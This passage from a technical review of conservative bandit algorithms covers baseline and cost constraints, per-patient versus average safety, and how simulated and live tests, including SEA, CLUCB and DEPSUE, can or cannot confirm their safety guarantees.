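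*Contextual Conservative Interleaving Bandits* (Takemura, 2023) extends the idea to items whose features change from round to round, as they do when each user has a different history. The safety constraint compares the items shown in a round with the baseline's items in that round, so earlier gains don't count. The paper's method, Greedy on Confidence Widths, adds this constraint to a standard bandit algorithm. It satisfies the constraint in every round with high probability, and its regret grows at close to the best possible rate if the standard algorithm's does. The paper proves nearly optimal regret for two standard algorithms when the permitted sets of items form the bases of a matroid, a structure in which items can be exchanged one at a time. Examples include choosing any ten of 100 products or one product from each category.

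### A separate limit on harm

So far the constraint has applied to the reward, but a drug can relieve symptoms and still have serious side effects. Pacchiano and colleagues give each action a reward and a separate cost, both of which the learner observes after acting. The expected cost must stay below a limit τ in every round. In another of their examples, an app sends notifications. The reward is the user's engagement, and the cost reflects the chance that the user gets tired of the notifications and opts out.

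The learner needs one action whose cost c₀ is strictly below τ, for the same reason that the reward version needs slack. It computes an upper bound on each action's cost, considers only the actions whose bound is at most τ, and plays the one of these with the highest upper bound on reward.

This creates a difficulty for the regret proof. Ordinary UCB methods work because the chosen action's upper bound is at least the best action's reward, but here the best action may not yet be provably safe. The learner can still play a mixture of it and the safe action. Pacchiano and colleagues make the reward bounds wider by a factor of

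1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀),

where r₀ is the safe action's reward and 1 is the highest possible reward. The extra width makes up for the reward that the mixture loses, so its upper bound is again at least the best action's reward. The regret is of order d√T times this factor. For a standard drug with a success rate of 0.5, a side-effect rate of 10% and a limit of 20%, the factor is 11. If the limit were 15%, it would be 21.

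Some of this regret is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that over a long enough run, every algorithm has a regret of at least (1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²) on some problem. This bound is about 2 in the drug example, but it rises to 238 if the safe drug's side-effect rate is one percentage point below the limit. It isn't known whether the dependence on the square of the gap, τ − c₀, is exact.

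### Safe for each patient or safe on average

Pacchiano and colleagues also study a weaker constraint, which limits the expected cost of the learner's policy instead of the cost of each action it draws. The learner can then explore even when actions are unrelated, by choosing at random between a safe action and a risky one.

In the drug example, before testing, the new drug's side-effect rate could be anything up to 100%. Under the stricter rule, every patient can get a mixture with one ninth of the new drug, because 8/9 × 10% + 1/9 × 100% = 20%. Under the weaker rule, one patient in nine, chosen at random, can get the full dose. Both choices keep the average side-effect rate within 20%. The second produces nine times as much information about the new drug, but puts all of the risk on the patients chosen to receive it.

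The inequality persists after exploration ends. Suppose the new drug is more effective but has a side-effect rate of 40%. Under the stricter rule, each patient gets a mixture with one third of the new drug and has a 20% risk. Under the weaker rule, a third of the patients have a 40% risk and the rest have 10%. With one cost limit, some optimal policy always uses at most two actions, so permanent random assignment of this kind is a normal result of the method. Pacchiano and colleagues prefer the weaker rule for many applications because the stricter one often leads to overly cautious strategies, which is a good argument for notifications but a much weaker one for drugs.

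An average over sites can hide harm in the same way. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) considers a network of learners that all take the same action but each have their own reward parameters. They start with the same mixtures that Moradipari and colleagues use, and share their observations with their neighbours. The constraint applies in every round, but only to the network's average reward. Suppose ten hospitals use a treatment with a success rate of 50%, and a new treatment works for 60% of patients at nine of them and for nobody at the tenth. The new treatment's average is 54%, so the network would adopt it, and the tenth hospital would have no successes from then on.

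The benefit of sharing data is also smaller than Afsharrad and colleagues claim. They state that regret falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of learners. But their confidence radius includes two terms that don't shrink as learners join, and these make up nearly all of the radius under the settings of their experiments. The estimation error after 1,000 rounds fell from 0.0033 with one learner to 0.0011 with ten, as 1/√N predicts, but only from 0.00055 with 100 learners to 0.00052 with 1,000.

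Sharing data across tasks can reduce regret even when the actions chosen for each task must satisfy the constraint in every round. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (May 2026) studies tasks whose reward weights are different combinations of r shared factors, which the learner estimates from all the data together. For M tasks with d features each, regret over T rounds is of order √(rMT), compared with Md√T for separate learners. With 100 tasks, 100 features and two shared factors, that is about 700 times less, ignoring constants.

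The safety argument is more fragile than one based on an expanding safe set. The learner plays mixtures near the baseline for the first √T rounds, then plays the action that looks best, without a safety check. A theorem shows that this is safe if the first phase produced enough data, but the learner can't verify all of the theorem's conditions. The proof also assumes that the features of the chosen actions follow a normal distribution. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is restrictive after the first phase, when the learner picks its actions deliberately.

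### Safe expected costs and harmful outcomes

Even a constraint that applies to every patient usually limits only the expected toxicity, whereas Dragazis and Pacchiano's rule, described earlier, limits the toxicity a patient actually experiences. In their tests, a method that limited only the expected toxicity exceeded the limit in 13% to 24% of rounds, depending on the limit, while their method exceeded it in 0.02%. They had no large medical dataset with detailed patient records, so their real-world test used NASA measurements of batteries, with current as the dose and temperature as the toxicity.

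Their learner doesn't need a baseline, because giving no drug is always safe and even an untested drug has some small dose that is safe. But the extra protection greatly reduces the benefit to patients. In the earlier example, the rule cut the permitted dose from 100% to 45%. Benefit is proportional to the drug's strength in their model, so patients lose more than half the benefit. The regret bound doesn't include this loss, because regret is relative to the best policy that obeys the same rule.

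A limit on actual outcomes can still be met while the same people are harmed every time. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's model, the random variation in toxicity includes physiological differences that the patient's recorded features don't capture. Suppose 4% of patients lack an enzyme that breaks down the drug, and the permitted dose is toxic for all of them and for nobody else. If the hospital doesn't test for the enzyme, the learner can't distinguish these patients from the others. Each new patient then has a 4% chance of exceeding the limit, which satisfies the rule at δ = 0.05. If the hospital does test for the enzyme and records the result as a feature, the rule applies to those patients separately, and the learner has to lower their dose.

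## How the guarantees have been tested

Nearly all tests use simulated problems, in which the experimenter knows the expected reward of every action and can check exactly whether the learner met the constraint. The guarantee is hard to verify on a live system because nobody sees what the baseline would have earned in the rounds when the learner acted in its place.

### Turning labelled data into a bandit

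Many simulations start from an ordinary dataset that comes with the right answers. For text classification, Jagerman and colleagues run each round like this:

1. The simulator shows the learner a document and hides its label.
2. The learner picks one of the possible labels.
3. The simulator returns a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one, without revealing which label was right.

The learner gets only bandit feedback, while the experimenter can look up how any other policy would have done on the same documents.

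Search data, in which people have graded each document's relevance from 0 to 4, also need a model of the user. The simulated user examines the document at rank i with probability (1/i)^η, where η sets how quickly attention falls, and then clicks with a probability that depends on the grade:

| Click setting | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
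| Position-biased | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Near-random | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 |

A simulation of this kind leaves out several ways a guarantee can fail. The simulated users' tastes never change, and the learner is given the exact probability that a user examines each rank. In many tests of budget methods, including those by Garcelon and colleagues, the rewards also follow the linear model that the algorithm assumes.

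### What to measure

Because the guarantees for budget methods cover all rounds together, the relevant measure is the share of runs with at least one violation. Other summaries can make the results look much better. Suppose 5 runs out of 100 break the constraint, each for 20 of its 1,000 rounds. Then 5% of runs have a violation, but only 0.1% of all rounds do.

Averaging over runs before checking the constraint, as Deb and Ghavamzadeh did in October 2026, hides even more. For example, if the learner must keep 95% of the baseline's reward, and 49 runs keep all of it while one keeps half, the average is 99%, which meets the constraint even though one run violated it.

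A company also wants to know how much reward the learner collected while learning, compared with the baseline, and how good its final policy is. Researchers usually score the final policy on held-out data, but a good score doesn't show that learning was safe.

### How many runs a claim needs

If each run violates the baseline constraint with probability p, then n independent runs all satisfy it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So after n runs without a violation, the experimenter can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/n.

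Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they have discussed it in the literature since 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no adverse events doesn't prove a treatment safe, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. The same questions apply to simulated runs.

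| Failure probability δ to confirm | Runs needed with no violation | Runs needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

By this measure, Khezeli and Bitar's 250 runs without an unsafe action indicate a failure rate below about 1.2% in their simulation. Even if every run had been safe, Deb and Ghavamzadeh's 50 runs could only have shown a rate below 6%.

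These limits apply only to the kind of problem simulated, whereas a theorem covers every problem that meets its assumptions, including the least favourable one. If an algorithm always failed on one problem in 10,000, a simulation of 1,000 randomly drawn problems would probably not include any on which it fails.

### Kazerouni and colleagues' simulation

Kazerouni and colleagues tested CLUCB on problems with 100 actions and four features. They drew the features and the reward weights from a normal distribution, keeping only draws in which every action had a positive expected reward, and added normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each reward. The baseline always took the tenth-best action. They set δ to 0.001 and averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds.

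CLUCB's regret per round stayed level at first, because the algorithm was following the baseline, and then fell towards that of ordinary linear UCB. It fell sooner when the slack α was larger. Kazerouni and colleagues report that CLUCB always satisfied the constraint over the first 1,000 rounds, whatever the slack. Ordinary linear UCB broke it in a significant share of those rounds, especially when the slack was small.

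The comparison with linear UCB makes this a useful test because it shows that the problems were dangerous for a learner without a safety check. But 1,000 safe runs only put the failure rate below about 0.3%, three times the guaranteed limit of 0.1%. If CLUCB failed in 0.1% of runs, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs, and if it failed in 0.2%, the chance would be 14%.

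A larger δ would have made the same number of runs more informative. With δ = 0.05, for example, 1,000 runs without a violation would have easily confirmed the guarantee and shown that the true failure rate was less than a sixteenth of the permitted rate. A company could use that result to judge how much caution it could give up.

The violation counts cover only the first 1,000 rounds of runs that lasted 40,000. Later violations are less likely, because the learner has usually built up a large budget by then, but the published figures don't rule them out.

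### SEA on text and search data

Jagerman and colleagues tested SEA, which replaces the deployed policy only after a test on logged data, on three classification datasets and three search datasets. The classification datasets are USPS (handwritten digits in 10 classes), 20 Newsgroups (messages from 20 discussion groups) and RCV1 (news stories in 53 classes). The search datasets are MSLR10k, Yahoo Webscope and Istella-s, which each have 10,000 to about 36,000 queries.

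SEA needs a baseline with room for improvement, so the experiments used baselines trained on very little data: 1% of the training set for classification and 0.1% for search, which is at most 36 queries. The classification baselines chose the right label about 60% of the time, except on 20 Newsgroups, where the figure was 40%. Every learner started as a copy of the baseline.

The classification experiments used both the exact rewards described above and a near-random version, in which the right label earned a reward with probability 0.6 and a wrong one with probability 0.4. This noise makes learning harder, but it also reduces the reward lost by choosing a wrong label. A baseline that is right 60% of the time earns an average of 0.52 per round, while a learner that is always wrong earns 0.4, only 23% less.

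The table gives the average reward each learner gained over the baseline in a million rounds. BSEA is the version of SEA that compares estimated values without confidence bounds.

| Dataset and rewards | SEA | BSEA | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS, exact | 338,000 | 342,000 | 117,000 |
| 20 Newsgroups, exact | 540,000 | 564,000 | 500,000 |
| RCV1, exact | 282,000 | 322,000 | 283,000 |
| USPS, near-random | 55,000 | 52,000 | 7,000 |
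| 20 Newsgroups, near-random | 48,000 | 58,000 | 57,000 |
| RCV1, near-random | 22,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 |

In the classification experiments, only epsilon-greedy on RCV1 with near-random rewards fell significantly below the baseline. It trailed by about 1,360 after 100,000 rounds but had recovered by the end. On USPS, LinUCB and Thompson sampling earned slightly more than SEA with both kinds of reward. Jagerman and colleagues left out CLUCB because it requires a lot of computation, which is a real obstacle on the two text datasets. But USPS has only 256 features, and LinUCB, which needs similar matrix calculations, ran on it without trouble, so they could probably have compared SEA directly with a budget method there.

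For search, the learners ran for ten million queries. Jagerman and colleagues scored each results page by NDCG@10, which uses the human grades to rate the top ten results from 0 to 1, with more weight on higher ranks. The main online competitor was a version of the standard ranking method RankSVM that learns from clicks as they arrive. The table shows the total NDCG gained over the baseline.

| Dataset and clicks | Online RankSVM | SEA | BSEA |
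|---|---|---|---|
| MSLR10k, perfect | 1,180,000 | 996,000 | 1,125,000 |
| Yahoo, perfect | 731,000 | 670,000 | 688,000 |
| Istella-s, perfect | 631,000 | 625,000 | 630,000 |
| MSLR10k, position-biased | 725,000 | 635,000 | 928,000 |
| Yahoo, position-biased | 643,000 | 634,000 | 614,000 |
| Istella-s, position-biased | 561,000 | 582,000 | 603,000 |
| MSLR10k, near-random | 850,000 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
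| Yahoo, near-random | 403,000 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Istella-s, near-random | −138,000 | 0 | 0 |

When clicks on Istella-s were nearly random, SEA kept using the baseline policy, while RankSVM made the results worse. Human graders marked 89% of the documents in this dataset as irrelevant. If a user examined documents at random, about 86% of the clicks would go to irrelevant ones, compared with 48% on MSLR10k.

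How serious RankSVM's loss was depends on the slack. The baseline scored a little over 0.6 per query, so a loss of 138,000 points is about 2% of the baseline's total, well within a slack of 10%. But the average loss was more than 10% at the earlier checkpoints, after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, so RankSVM broke that limit early on, which the final total doesn't show.

On MSLR10k with near-random clicks, SEA was so cautious that it never deployed a new ranker, and it gained practically nothing. RankSVM gained 0.085 points per query on a baseline of about 0.32, an improvement of more than a quarter. At its worst recorded checkpoint, after 10,000 queries, RankSVM had accumulated 24 fewer points than the baseline on average. That is less than 1% of the baseline's total, so a company willing to risk 1% could have let the learner explore and kept nearly all of the gain.

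### Held-out scores and the cumulative constraint

Jagerman and colleagues define safety by the total reward collected so far, but they assess SEA's safety mainly by plotting the current policy's score on held-out data. These measures can lead to different conclusions. On Istella-s with near-random clicks, they also ran dueling bandit gradient descent, which tries random changes to the ranker and keeps those that users seem to prefer. Its final ranker scored 0.64 on held-out queries, the same as SEA's, but its total reward after a million queries was more than 10,000 points below the baseline's.

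Average reward during training can also be higher than the final policy's score on new data. On 20 Newsgroups with exact rewards, SEA averaged about 0.94 over its million training rounds, but its final policy scored only 0.85 on new documents. The training set has about 16,000 documents, so the learner saw each one roughly 60 times and could learn its label. With real users, cases would repeat less often.

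The tables of cumulative reward match the definition more closely, although they record totals only at rounds that are powers of ten. A few of SEA's averages are slightly below the baseline, such as −0.33 after 100 rounds on 20 Newsgroups with near-random rewards. These shortfalls are negligible, but SEA did not stay at or above the baseline in every round.

The paper doesn't state the number of runs. Rewards in the classification task are whole numbers, and the published averages are all multiples of 1/15, which is consistent with 15 runs. Fifteen safe runs put the failure rate below 18%, so the runs from a single setting can't confirm the 10% limit that SEA's theorem permits for each deployment decision. Counting every possible deployment as a separate trial wouldn't help, because all the decisions in a run depend on the same growing log. Combining all the settings would reduce the upper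 bound, but it would include runs in which SEA never deployed anything and so had no chance to fail.

### Loose bounds or easy tests

BSEA has no confidence bounds, yet Jagerman and colleagues found it as safe as SEA in every setting. It collected more reward than SEA in ten of the 15 settings, less in two and the same in three.

One explanation is that SEA's bounds are too wide to justify the lost performance. On 20 Newsgroups with exact rewards, SEA's gain was 44% lower than BSEA's after 10,000 rounds, but only 4% lower after a million. On MSLR10k with position-biased clicks, it was still 32% lower after ten million queries.

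The other explanation is that the tests were too easy to need bounds. The baselines were weak and the learners changed gradually, so most changes were improvements. Even without a safety check, online learners did significantly worse than the baseline in only two of the 15 settings.

There is stronger evidence that the tests were easy. In the most dangerous setting, Istella-s with near-random clicks, BSEA kept the baseline just as SEA did, so comparing estimated values before deployment was enough to prevent the loss without the bounds. The bounds would matter for a candidate that is slightly worse than the baseline but looks better by chance, as in the earlier BSEA example. These experiments contain no known case like this, so they measure the drawbacks of the bounds but provide little evidence about the losses the bounds prevent.

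SEA failed to improve with near-random clicks on MSLR10k and Yahoo, probably because its training method produced no policy worth deploying. Wide bounds don't explain this failure either, since BSEA did no better. A learner trained only on the baseline's logs also ended with the same held-out scores. In other experiments, Jagerman found that learning from reweighted logs works poorly when clicks are very noisy, because the weights add variance. RankSVM, by contrast, could collect data on rankings it chose.

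### Harder simulations since 2025

Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, built a test in which learners without a safety check reliably fail. They used Wikipedia articles with 10,000 possible labels, of which the baseline could choose only 8,000. A correct label earned a reward with probability 0.8 and an incorrect one with probability 0.2. The learner had to keep at least 95% of the baseline's value while trying labels that did not appear in the logged data.

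DEPSUE combines a deployment test with a budget. It deploys the first new policy only if that policy's lower confidence bound is above the required value. Each later policy can also use the surplus from earlier ones. If the requirement is 0.95 and the first policy earned 1.05, the second needs a lower bound of only 0.85, which leaves room to try new labels.

They ran every method 30 times. With the strongest of three baselines, the results were:

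| Method | Runs that broke the limit | Value relative to the baseline | Share of choices that were new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on logs, no safety check | 30 of 30 | 0.56 | 13% |
| Baseline with 5% random trials of new labels | 0 of 30 | 0.98 | 5% |
| DEPSUE, one deployment | 0 of 30 | 1.04 | 1% |
| DEPSUE, five deployments | 2 of 30 | 0.97 | 2% |

The learner without a check failed because its reward model overestimated the rewards of poor labels. This failure shows that a candidate policy that depends on such a model needs a check before deployment. Kiyohara and colleagues didn't establish whether the check needs confidence bounds, because they didn't include a method like BSEA that compares estimates alone.

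They report failures per run, which is the right measure, but 30 runs are few. No failures in 30 runs is consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, and two failures with a rate of up to about 20%. DEPSUE's guarantee also has two weaknesses. Training repeatedly adjusts the policy according to its lower bound on the test data, so those data are no longer independent of the policy. The surplus from earlier deployments is a plain average with no allowance for noise.

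Fixed random trials did surprisingly well against the strongest baseline. They explored more than DEPSUE and couldn't break the limit, because 95% of traffic always stayed with the baseline. DEPSUE with five deployments explored more than the trials only when the baseline was weaker. In those two cases, 7% and 11% of its choices went to new labels, and it never violated the limit.

### Evidence from live systems

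Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no live test of a baseline guarantee. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (2026) studies learners that must not fall too far behind a control group, but its aims are mainly theoretical. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses data from past A/B tests to judge whether a contextual bandit is worth deploying, and recommends checking such judgements with controlled live experiments.

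*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes live contextual bandits in a case study with five actions. It compared several reward signals the company could train on, and none produced a policy that beat the one already in use. A later deployment had no measurable effect on the main business result, which the paper attributes to actions that performed almost identically for the users who mattered most. If all actions perform alike, exploring loses no reward and any learner satisfies the constraint, so a deployment like this couldn't test a safety guarantee even if someone had measured compliance. The live test at Target described earlier had more at stake, but it used LinUCB without a guarantee.

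To measure violations in a live system, a company would have to keep a random group of users on the baseline for comparison. Suppose both policies have a click rate of 0.5 and the slack is 10%, or 0.05 clicks per user. With 100 users in each group, the standard error of the comparison is 0.067, larger than the slack. With 1,000 in each group, it falls to 0.021. The company would have trouble detecting a violation in the first few hundred rounds, when an exploring learner is most likely to cause one.

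A live deployment is also a single run, and one safe run is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95%. To confirm δ = 0.05, a company would need to run 59 separate learners, perhaps one for each regional market, without a single violation. A holiday or a software fault could affect many markets at once, so 59 markets might amount to far fewer independent runs. A single live run can still show where assumptions fail in practice, for example because propensities are recorded wrongly or rewards drift. Simulations usually leave out such problems.
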